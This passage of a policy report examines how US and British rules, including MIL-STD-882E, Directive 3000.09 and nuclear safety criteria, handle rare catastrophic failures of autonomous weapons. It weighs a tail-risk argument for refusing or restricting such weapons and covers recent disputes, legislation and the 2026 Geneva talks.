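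The matrix is much harder to apply to targeting errors. In the invented fleet from earlier, each ship meets 10,000 contacts a year, or 250,000 over its 25-year life. To be rated "remote", its weapon would have to attack a harmless contact less than once in 250 million contacts. By the rule of three, testers would need 750 million error-free trials to show this. A weapon that erred once in a million contacts would be extremely accurate for current recognition software, but the chance of a wrong engagement during each ship's life would still be 22%, which counts as "frequent".

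### Why software gets a grade instead of a probability

Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers grade software by how much control it has and how severe a mishap could be. The grade determines how much work they must do to find the software's faults. The standard does not require them to estimate how often the software will fail, because new software has no failure history to base an estimate on.

For a catastrophic hazard, the grades work like this:

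| Degree of control | Example on a drone boat | Required safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing could stop a mistake in time | Software that launches missiles with no separate check | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to act | The same software, with a separate monitor that can block a launch | The same |
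| Redundant and fault-tolerant: something else must complete the command | Software that prepares a launch for an operator to approve | The same, without the code analysis |
| Influential: the software informs a decision | A display of nearby shipping | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| No safety impact | A log of fuel purchases | None |

The standard and Directive 3000.09 use "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" differently. The directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target, while the standard classifies software by whether anything can stop a mistake in time. A supervised close-in gun is autonomous under the directive, but its software could fall into either of the standard's top two categories, depending on whether a safeguard could act before the gun fired.

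Under the standard, engineers must record the software's contribution to the risk as High if a programme skips the work required for the highest grade. This gives managers a reason to pay for the work. But completing it does not show that the software makes fewer than one error per million decisions, and nobody has good general data on how much each extra step reduces the failure rate.

Grading is a sound response to the limits of testing because it doesn't require anyone to invent a number. But it suits conventional programs better than neural networks. An engineer reading a conventional program may notice that it confuses metres with feet. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions of values learned from data, so reading its code reveals little about how it will classify a ferry in fog.

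### The weapon-safety boards

Specialists from outside a programme also examine the evidence, because the programme's own engineers might overlook a hazard or play it down. The US Navy's main body for this review is the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. The Navy set it up after a rocket fired by accident across the crowded flight deck of the aircraft carrier *Forrestal* in July 1967, starting a fire that killed 134 sailors. The board has specialist panels for fuzes and software, and it can advise against testing or fielding a weapon until the programme corrects a fault.

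When more than one service will use a weapon, the services' safety boards can examine it in a joint review. The programme then makes its case once, and each service can raise hazards specific to its own ships, aircraft or bases. This would be useful for a drone boat that both the Navy and special operations forces intended to use.

The boards can recognise a fault they have seen in another weapon, which a programme working alone might miss. But their traditional expertise is in fires, explosions and accidental launches, so they are less well placed to judge how a rival government would react if a missile hit its frigate. They do not normally publish their findings, so outsiders cannot check how often they have stopped a weapon.

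### Directive 3000.09 and senior review

Directive 3000.09 adds requirements specific to autonomy. One aim is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, which means reducing those engagements to "acceptable levels". The directive gives no number for an acceptable level, but it assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee research into "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous functions. The Department of Defense therefore treated numerical limits as something to develop in 2023, and it does not appear to have published any since.

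The test requirements apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and check that any change made after the main operational test has not weakened critical safety features.

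The directive also requires evidence that engineers can reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Each correction makes the testing requirement harder to meet, because it creates a version with a shorter test record. The directive addresses this by requiring "appropriate" retesting, but leaves testers to decide how much retesting is appropriate.

The directive handles tail risk better than the matrix in one respect. It requires testing to meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". The directive does not limit these consequences to deaths and financial losses, so reviewers could demand more evidence for a boat that will patrol near a nuclear-armed rival than for the same boat off a friendly coast.

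Senior officials review the weapon twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. A working group of lawyers, testers, engineers and military staff advises them.

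Before development, these officials check that the design limits the risk to "non-targets" and that the test plan is adequate. Before fielding, they check the test results, the training, the controls and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

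An early review could catch the kind of design fault that Ding found behind the *Vincennes* and Patriot accidents. But the directive does not require the people who will operate the weapon to take part in the early senior review.

### Who can skip senior review

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to select targets themselves
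- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or bases against objects in sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal means against objects, such as jamming a drone's radio

The case for exempting defensive weapons from review by the most senior officials is that navies have decades of experience with them, a missile attack leaves little time for any other response, and the weapons aim at objects, not people. But the Patriot missiles that killed three friendly airmen in 2003 came from an operator-supervised system deployed to defend against missiles. A new weapon of the same kind could qualify for the exemption, though it would still need testing, a legal review and a safety assessment.

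The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them, so it could cover a drone that can attack alone, such as the Altius in Just Security's example. The directive requires commanders to get specific approval before using an exempt weapon in a way that would need senior review. This safeguard depends largely on whether commanders obey the rule in a war, when the enemy is jamming their links to the weapon and its autonomous mode is most useful.

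In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews at the request of any of the four reviewing officials. The weapon must still meet the directive's test requirements, but the directive sets no time limit on the waiver and does not require a review once the emergency is over. A wartime waiver can be reasonable if ships are being lost for lack of a defence, but war is also when a weapon meets the most unfamiliar conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, a provision of the defence act for fiscal 2026 now requires Congress to be told of any waiver.

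Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version of the directive made the process clearer by adding a flowchart and the working group, but set no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it "an inadequate response" to the risks and wanted transparent reviews and rare waivers.

Little is publicly known about the reviews. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023), an American defence news site, that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Outsiders do not know how many weapons officials have approved, rejected or sent back, so they cannot tell whether the process is demanding or a formality. Some members of Congress may know, because the defence act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to send Congress an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

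### Why nuclear weapons have numerical limits

The United States does set numerical limits for one kind of weapon accident. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, issued criteria for accidental nuclear detonation:

| Situation | Highest allowed probability |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling, before the warhead receives the signal to arm | 1 in 1 billion over the life of a warhead |
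| An accident such as a fire or plane crash, before the signal to arm | 1 in 1 million per accident |
| The warhead's conventional explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in 1 million chance of a nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT |

Accidents had shown the need for such limits. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to detonate, and a government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion.

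No test could directly show a probability as low as one in a billion. Designers still thought they could meet the criteria because the problem was much narrower than target recognition, which can require telling a warship from a ferry. A warhead only has to stay inert until it receives particular signals, and a small number of physical parts can enforce that.

Since the late 1970s, American designers have used "strong links", switches that keep electrical energy away from the detonators until they receive a distinctive signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. They pair these with "weak links", parts that break early in a fire and disable the warhead before the strong links can fail. Suppose a warhead has two strong links, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an accident. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. Engineers can burn, crush and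 shock a few thousand of each link to support the 1 in 1,000 figure.

The assumption that the two links fail independently is the weak point here too, since one fire heats both. The calculations can also be wrong. In 1990 a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell told Congress that improved computer models had shown the risk of accidental detonation in some warheads to be greater than experts had believed. The numerical limits had been in force for more than 20 years by then. They gave the experts a standard for judging the new results, though they did not guarantee safety.

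The criteria also omit some paths to an accidental nuclear explosion, such as a president ordering an attack because of a false alarm. The closest equivalent for a drone boat is the boat itself misclassifying a ferry as a warship.

A navy could still borrow part of the method. It could set a limit of one in a million for the chance that a boat's missiles fire before someone arms them in a designated area, or after a timer has disarmed them. Separate switches could block firing at those times, and engineers could test the switches without knowing what every ferry looks like on radar. The limit would not reduce the chance of a wrong engagement while the boat was armed, but it would give designers a numerical target for the part of the risk they can control best.

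### Britain's tests of reasonableness

Joint Service Publication 936, the British Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable military AI, sets "appropriate human oversight" as its standard for human control, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The policy makes senior officers responsible for AI in each main part of the ministry and requires them to consider ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life. Like the American directive, it relies on judgement and evidence instead of a general limit on errors.

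British defence safety rules also require contractors to produce a safety case and to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a separate launch monitor would cost £100,000 a boat and remove most of the chance of hitting a ferry. The developer would probably have to fit it, even if the boat already had an acceptable rating on a matrix like the American one.

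This approach keeps up pressure to improve a weapon after it has passed a threshold. But it requires an estimate of how much risk each measure removes, which brings back the problem of very small probabilities. It also does not settle how much military advantage a navy should give up for safety.

In guidance from 2001, Britain's civilian safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, proposed treating the risk from a single major industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people was likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit was not written for weapons, whose operators, unlike a site's owner, may face an enemy trying to cause an accident. But it shows that a regulator can limit the risk of large accidents separately from the risk of ordinary ones, which MIL-STD-882E does not do.

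### The revision that was due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and required a review of the directive every year. CSIS notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without publishing it. Congress should know which, because a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change. The 2023 version remains the best public guide to the rules, but it may no longer be in force.

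The memorandum gives mixed guidance on the revision. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for rigorous testing and AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, but gives no failure rate. It also orders officials to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days. Those methods could make test results easier to compare across weapons, even without a common limit.

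A week after the memorandum, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego warned the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter about the danger of a hasty revision. Gallego (2026) wrote that fewer safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might trigger such an accident so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces.

A Pentagon official answered such concerns by saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may describe current practice, but the 2023 directive does not require a human in the loop for every engagement.

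Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it fields. Commanders have good reasons to avoid weapons that might hit their own side, but those reasons are weaker for very rare accidents, since most commanders will finish their careers without seeing one.

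Another change came in November 2026, when Hegseth issued guidance meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster approval could save lives at bases and on ships already under attack. But the danger of shooting at the wrong aircraft, shown by the Patriot and *Gettysburg* cases, would remain.

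### Congress, the test office and the new command

Congress has considered putting much of the directive into law, so that a defence secretary could not weaken it alone. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would make the review process a legal requirement and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require ways to supervise and stop these weapons, and records of how they select targets. The bill largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

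The bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could supply some of the evidence that accident records lack, though analysts could calculate error rates only if units also reported how much they used the weapons. Units might be reluctant to report their own mistakes if a report could end an officer's career. Civil aviation has reduced this problem by giving people who report errors some protection from punishment.

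Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version of the bill in July to protest the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed in December. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Until a final bill becomes law, the Pentagon has no legal duty to keep the review process in its present form or to set up the repository.

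The Senate committee's plan relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office, which Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people who develop and buy them. The office would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. But the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2025, Hegseth ordered it to reduce its staff by about half. The services do most of the testing themselves, so the number of trials might not fall as sharply. The cuts would mostly reduce the number of independent people who can question whether the trials resembled war.

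The Senate bill would also permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. A summary by PolicyRisk adds that its commander would become the main authority for operational testing of such systems. This could bring users into testing earlier, as Ding recommends, but it would also make one commander responsible for both getting weapons into service and judging whether they are ready.

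Hegseth announced plans for such a command, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and have an initial version working by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. Under the 2023 directive, the new command would still need senior review for a weapon that attacked ships on its own, unless the deputy secretary waived the review.

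## The argument from tail risk, premise by premise

Officials who review an autonomous weapon can approve it, refuse it or approve it with limits. The argument from tail risk is a case for refusing or limiting a weapon even if it does well in tests and usually makes fewer mistakes than a crew. It has four premises:

1. Some failures of the weapon could cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody can show that the probability of such a failure is low enough.
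3. When rare losses make up most of the expected harm, good average performance does not justify approval.
4. A safer alternative exists at a tolerable cost.

If all four premises are true, officials should refuse the weapon or restrict its use. The argument can succeed even if a catastrophe is very unlikely, so its strength depends on how low the probability must be for the weapon to be acceptable.

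### The break-even point

Suppose a fleet of autonomous boats saves 50 lives a year, mostly sailors who would otherwise serve on crewed ships in dangerous waters. The boats could also start a war that kills a million people. If p is the chance of that war each year, the gains and losses balance when:

p × 1,000,000 = 50, so p = 1 in 20,000

Below that figure, on average, the boats save more people than they kill. Over 20 years at exactly that figure, they would save 1,000 lives and have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people.

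The break-even point depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe. The last column uses the same 95% confidence level as the rule of three.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Break-even chance per year | Years without a catastrophe needed to show that the risk is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (a destroyer's crew) | 1 in 6 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 2 million | 6 million |

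The invented escalation chain described earlier gave a risk of war of 6 in 100,000 a year. If the war killed a million people, that would mean 60 expected deaths a year against 50 lives saved, so the boats would narrowly fail on expected deaths. But the estimate of the risk could range from a thousandth of the break-even point to almost 600 times it.

### Could a failure be catastrophic?

Most autonomous weapons could not kill a million people by failing. A close-in gun can hit only what comes near the ship. Even if the invented fleet of 100 drone boats fired all 800 of its missiles at merchant ships, and each missile killed a crew of 25, 20,000 people would die. A million deaths would take a war, so at that scale the premise depends on escalation. The premise is most plausible for boats that carry long-range missiles near a nuclear-armed rival.

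Some people who have run armed forces accept this premise. Richard Danzig, US Secretary of the Navy from 1998 to 2001, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that superiority is "not synonymous with security", and that armed forces should expect accidents, emergent effects and sabotage when they adopt complex and opaque technologies. He wanted the United States to plan for accidents and to seek shared controls and treaties with other countries, because one country's accident could harm the rest. He did not conclude that the United States should give up these technologies.

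### Can anyone show that the risk is low enough?

A navy cannot wait 60,000 years, but it can split the problem into steps and test the first one. How accurate the boats must be depends on how likely a wrong engagement is to lead to war. The next table assumes that the boats meet 2,000 rival vessels a year and draws the probabilities of the later steps from the ranges in the escalation chain.

| Later steps | Chance that a wrong engagement leads to war | Wrong engagements at break-even | Error-free trials needed |
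|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | 1 in 200,000 | 10 a year | 600 |
| Middle | 1 in 830 | 1 every 24 years | 144,000 |
| Least favourable | 1 in 7 | 1 every 2,900 years | 17 million |

The top row is too lenient because it leaves out the people whom ten wrong engagements a year would kill directly. A good simulation could verify the middle row, provided that the simulated ships resemble real ones and the enemy tries nothing new. Simulation probably can't verify the bottom row.

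The premise is therefore true, but software is only part of the reason. Even a navy that knew its boats' exact error rate could not say whether it was low enough, because nobody knows how a rival would respond, and more testing would not change that. Planners can fairly point out that failing to prove a risk is low does not show that it is high.

### Why a good record is not enough

Suppose crewed patrol ships kill 55 people a year by mistake and autonomous boats doing the same work kill five. The boats also add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a war that kills a million people, which amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. Their expected toll is therefore 105 deaths a year, almost twice that of the crewed ships.

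The record would probably never show that the weapon was worse on average than the ships it replaced. Over 25 years there is a 99.75% chance that no such war occurs, and in that case the navy would count 1,250 lives saved and none lost. Officials who relied on the record would therefore keep approving the weapon.

If the added chance of war were instead 1 in 100,000, the boats' average toll would be 15 deaths a year, and approving them would be right. The boats would have the same record at either probability. So the premise is right that a good record does not justify approval, but the premise gives no reason to think that a weapon with a good record is dangerous.

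### Is there a safer alternative?

A navy could choose a middle option between unlimited autonomy and none, letting the boats fire on their own at incoming missiles but requiring an operator to approve every attack on a ship. Suppose this saves 40 lives a year instead of 50, because some boats would miss chances to protect crewed ships. Suppose also that an alert operator stops 90% of the errors that could lead to war.

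| Option | Lives saved a year | Added chance of war a year | Expected deaths a year | Net lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restrict | 40 | 1 in 200,000 | 5 | 35 |
| Approve without limits | 50 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | 0 |

Restriction is clearly best with these numbers, but its advantage depends on the operator catching the machine's mistakes. If operators accepted 65% of them, as students did in the automation-bias experiment, expected deaths would rise to 32.5 a year and the net benefit would fall to 7.5 lives. If the enemy also jammed the boats' links so often that the boats saved only 20 lives a year, restriction would cause a net loss of 12.5 lives a year, which is worse than either refusing the boats or approving them without limits.

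Danzig thinks that "we can't rely on the human as much as we'd like to think" and that engineers should design safeguards into the machine from the start (Freedberg 2018, *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*). By the time a decision reaches the operator, the machine may already have selected and filtered everything the operator sees. This is a good reason to add small magazines, timers and separate monitors, but a weaker reason to drop the operator, since a check that catches a third of the errors still has some value.

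A human check can also be too slow. The delay rules it out for a gun that has five seconds to stop a missile, but matters much less for attacks on ships, because a warship at 20 knots covers only about 600 metres in a minute and the boat has no crew to lose while an operator decides. The safer alternative therefore looks practical for most attacks on ships and impractical for most defence against missiles. The difficult case is a boat that has to attack ships after the enemy has cut its link, which is the mission for which navies most want autonomy.

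### Three rules for deciding

Two officials could agree on every number in the last table and still choose differently if they follow different rules for weighing unlikely disasters.

An official who maximises expected value picks the option that saves the most lives on average, which here is restriction. This rule weighs benefits against risks, but it treats a 1 in 20,000 chance of a million deaths as being as bad as 50 certain deaths, and many people would sacrifice more to avoid the larger disaster. If they counted the war as ten times as bad as its death toll implies, the restricted boats would save 40 lives but carry a penalty equivalent to 50 deaths, so refusal would be the better option.

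Another official might set a fixed ceiling and refuse any weapon whose chance of catastrophe exceeds it, whatever the weapon's benefits. A ceiling of 1 in 100,000 a year would allow the restricted boats and rule out the unrestricted ones. But the number is hard to choose. For industrial sites, the British safety regulator proposed a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people. If that limit shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for a million deaths would be 1 in 100 million a year, which neither version of the boats could meet. A ceiling for each weapon can also let the total risk grow, since 20 programmes at 1 in 100,000 each would add up to about 1 in 5,000.

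The most cautious official compares only the worst outcome of each option and picks the least bad, which in the table is refusal. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that a person who always followed this rule could never cross a street. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 with a narrower version, based on conditions that John Rawls had set out. He argued that the rule makes sense when nobody has reliable probabilities, when people care little about the gains they would give up, and when the other options have realistic outcomes that nobody could accept. Armed boats near a nuclear rival arguably meet the conditions about probabilities and outcomes, but they probably fail the condition about gains, because a navy cares a great deal about protecting its sailors and avoiding defeat.

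Restriction does well under the first two rules unless people are very averse to catastrophe or set a very low ceiling. It fails under the third rule, but most weapons would fail it too.

### Would machines make fewer mistakes than people?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known defender of the view that robots could behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is more certain. He added that it feels no anger or fear and can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. He cited the *Vincennes* as an example because he thought a machine could avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that may have misled its crew.

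Arkin was describing what robots might become, not what they could do in 2010. He later supported a moratorium on using them until they met the human standard. His argument is therefore compatible with refusing to approve a weapon today. Current ship-recognition software performs poorly in unfamiliar conditions, which suggests that the standard is hard to meet.

The human standard is not very high, though. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works largely for the US Navy, found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan. In Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17%.

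Such mistakes can begin well before anyone fires, as they did in a February 2010 attack in Uruzgan province. A drone crew watched three vehicles for about three and a half hours. Image analysts told the crew that children were present, but the troops who had to decide on the attack never learned this. A human made the final decision using information that other people had already distorted. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

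CNA concludes that governments should judge outcomes over the whole targeting process and worry less about who fires the weapon. It cites changes that the international force in Afghanistan made from 2009. Commanders studied normal civilian life in an area before an operation and placed snipers in advance so that troops would have less need for bombs. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. The force caused fewer civilian casualties, and its missions appeared no less effective.

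This is good evidence that planning can prevent mistakes, and a navy could do the same by deciding in advance where its boats may fire. But CNA's figures show only that people make many errors in a land war among civilians, not that machines would make fewer.

CNA also proposes that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong target. It suggests that if autonomous weapons did so less often, the law of war's duty to take feasible precautions might even favour using them. That comparison would work well for common errors, but it would miss a catastrophe that had not happened yet. It would also give the same result for 100 wrong engagements in one afternoon as for 100 spread over 20 years, although the first case could look like the start of a war.

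CNA would start with easier missions, such as those under water or in air defence, where weapons rarely meet civilians or can identify them easily. A gradual start is sensible, but air defence is not always easy, since all the mistaken shootdowns described earlier, by Patriot and warships, involved air-defence weapons.

### What refusal could cost

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, wrote in a memorandum on AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" here means how reliably an AI system does what its makers and users intend. The memorandum gave no estimate of either risk, but it raises the serious objection that refusing a weapon can lead to a catastrophe too.

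The direct harm from going without automatic defences is the loss of ships to attacks that crews are too slow to stop. If a navy lost one more destroyer every ten years as a result, and all 300 people aboard died, the deaths would average 30 a year. People who make the argument from tail risk can mostly accept this point, because the weapons that prevent such losses have short ranges and give little reason to fear a million deaths.

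Rejecting the weapons would lose many more lives if they would have deterred a war. If a fleet of autonomous boats cut the yearly chance of a war that would kill a million people by 1 in 10,000, it would save an average of 100 lives a year on top of the original 50, and the break-even chance of an accidental war would rise to about 1 in 6,700. If the boats instead tempted one side to strike first and raised the chance of war by the same amount, an average of 100 lives would be lost each year and only 50 saved, so the boats would do more harm than good even if they never had an accident.

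Nobody can test whether a weapon raises or lowers the risk of war by 1 in 10,000. Planners who fault critics for relying on unprovable probabilities rely on them too when they claim that a weapon will keep the peace. An official who used the most cautious rule, and compared only the worst outcomes, would also get no answer, because the worst outcome of either refusing or approving the weapon would be a war.

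Critics can reply that planners often compare fully autonomous boats with no boats at all, when they should compare them with restricted boats, which might deter nearly as well. This reply is strong in peacetime but weaker if the rival expects to jam the boats' links on the first day of a war, because boats that cannot fire without a link may not deter anyone.

### Would the argument forbid every weapon?

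Crewed warships can also start wars by mistake, and no navy has proved that the risk of this is below 1 in 20,000 a year. If the argument also ruled out crewed warships, most people would conclude that it was flawed.

The premise about a safer alternative prevents this in most cases. Giving up all its warships would leave a navy defenceless, which would not be tolerable, but it could require an operator's approval for attacks on ships and still have its boats.

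The objection does show that officials should look at the added risk, not the total. The record of crewed ships gave a very rough rate of 0.03 wrong engagements a year against a rival, compared with 0.05 in the invented chain. With the middle values for the later steps, that difference adds 2.4 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of war, or 24 expected deaths. The boats should pass if they replace crewed ships, because they would save 50 lives and add 24 expected deaths, but they should fail if they operate in addition to crewed ships, because the full 60 expected deaths would then count against them.

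Official plans are often unclear about whether uncrewed vessels will replace crewed ships or add to them. The calculation also assumes that boats and crews fail in similar ways. A shared fault could make ten boats fire at once, and a rival might find that much harder to forgive than one mistake by a nervous captain.

### Can tiny probabilities justify anything?

A critic could guess that a drone boat has a one in a billion chance each year of setting off events that kill all eight billion people. That is eight expected deaths a year, enough to outweigh the five lives the boat saves. A planner could answer with an equally unsupported one in a billion chance that the boat saves everyone. This kind of problem is called "Pascal's mugging", a term the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a 2009 dialogue about it in which an unarmed mugger talks Pascal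 out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. But the result depends on the period chosen. A risk of 1 in 20,000 a year would count as zero, while the same risk over 20 years, about 1 in 1,000, would not. A navy that assessed risk one mission at a time could treat almost any danger as zero.

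A better test is whether evidence supports the estimated probability. Warships have shot down the wrong aircraft, governments have misread accidents, and India's stray missile reportedly brought Pakistan close to striking back. Each of those steps has happened at least once, unlike anything in the eight-billion example. There is almost no evidence for the last step, from return fire to a large war. Officials can reasonably take the argument seriously when someone can describe a path like this one for a particular weapon and place, and dismiss it when a critic can offer only a very large number of deaths.

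### The critics' other reasons

The best-known critics do not rely on tail risk alone. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control" and prohibits autonomous weapons that target people. The coalition's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls such weapons a "critical ethical and legal issue" and warns that talks have focused so much on compliance with the law that governments may play down human control. A lower error rate would not answer the objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person, because that objection applies even when the machine identifies its target correctly.

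The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, comes closer to the argument from tail risk. In a March paper, the ICRC (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Like Stop Killer Robots, it also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and strictly restrict all others. It prefers to act before the weapons spread, and cites the ban on blinding lasers as a successful example. That ban was probably easier to agree on because armies gave up little by accepting it, whereas a navy that gave up autonomous boats might lose much more.

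It is unclear whether the proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons would cover a boat that attacks warships, because the boat targets a ship rather than a person, although hundreds of people may be aboard the ship. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons could cover the boat, but the ICRC does not specify an error rate at which a weapon becomes unpredictable. In an earlier paper, the ICRC (2019) pointed out that makers of civilian robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already have to meet stringent standards for reliability and human intervention. Those standards might be a starting point, though none of them has to account for an enemy's actions.

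### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons and could put troops and civilians at risk. He added that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable.

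Amodei's objection was therefore to the reliability of current systems and the lack of safeguards, and better evidence could in principle remove it. But he gave no error rate in the statement and did not define "reliable enough". He was also discussing general-purpose models, so his objection has little bearing on a close-in gun or a small program that recognises only missiles. Anthropic benefits commercially from a reputation for safety, though in this case it was also risking a contract worth up to $200 million.

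The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in March that the military needed a dependable partner for work on autonomy, and gave missile defence as a case where people might be too slow. Missile defence is one of the strongest examples for autonomy, but Directive 3000.09 already exempts many such supervised defences from senior review.

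After the refusal, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling did not settle how reliable the models are. The two sides disagreed more about who should set the limit than about error rates, and neither published evidence that would let outsiders judge whether the models were ready.

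### The Geneva talks

Governments had a chance to set limits themselves at the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

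The United States, Russia and Israel opposed treaty talks, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary guidelines and proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Russia has also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, Jurist reports.

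Russia held out longest over the wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a draft from about two o'clock on the final night that would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". This draft already left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the result.

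Government experts now have two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

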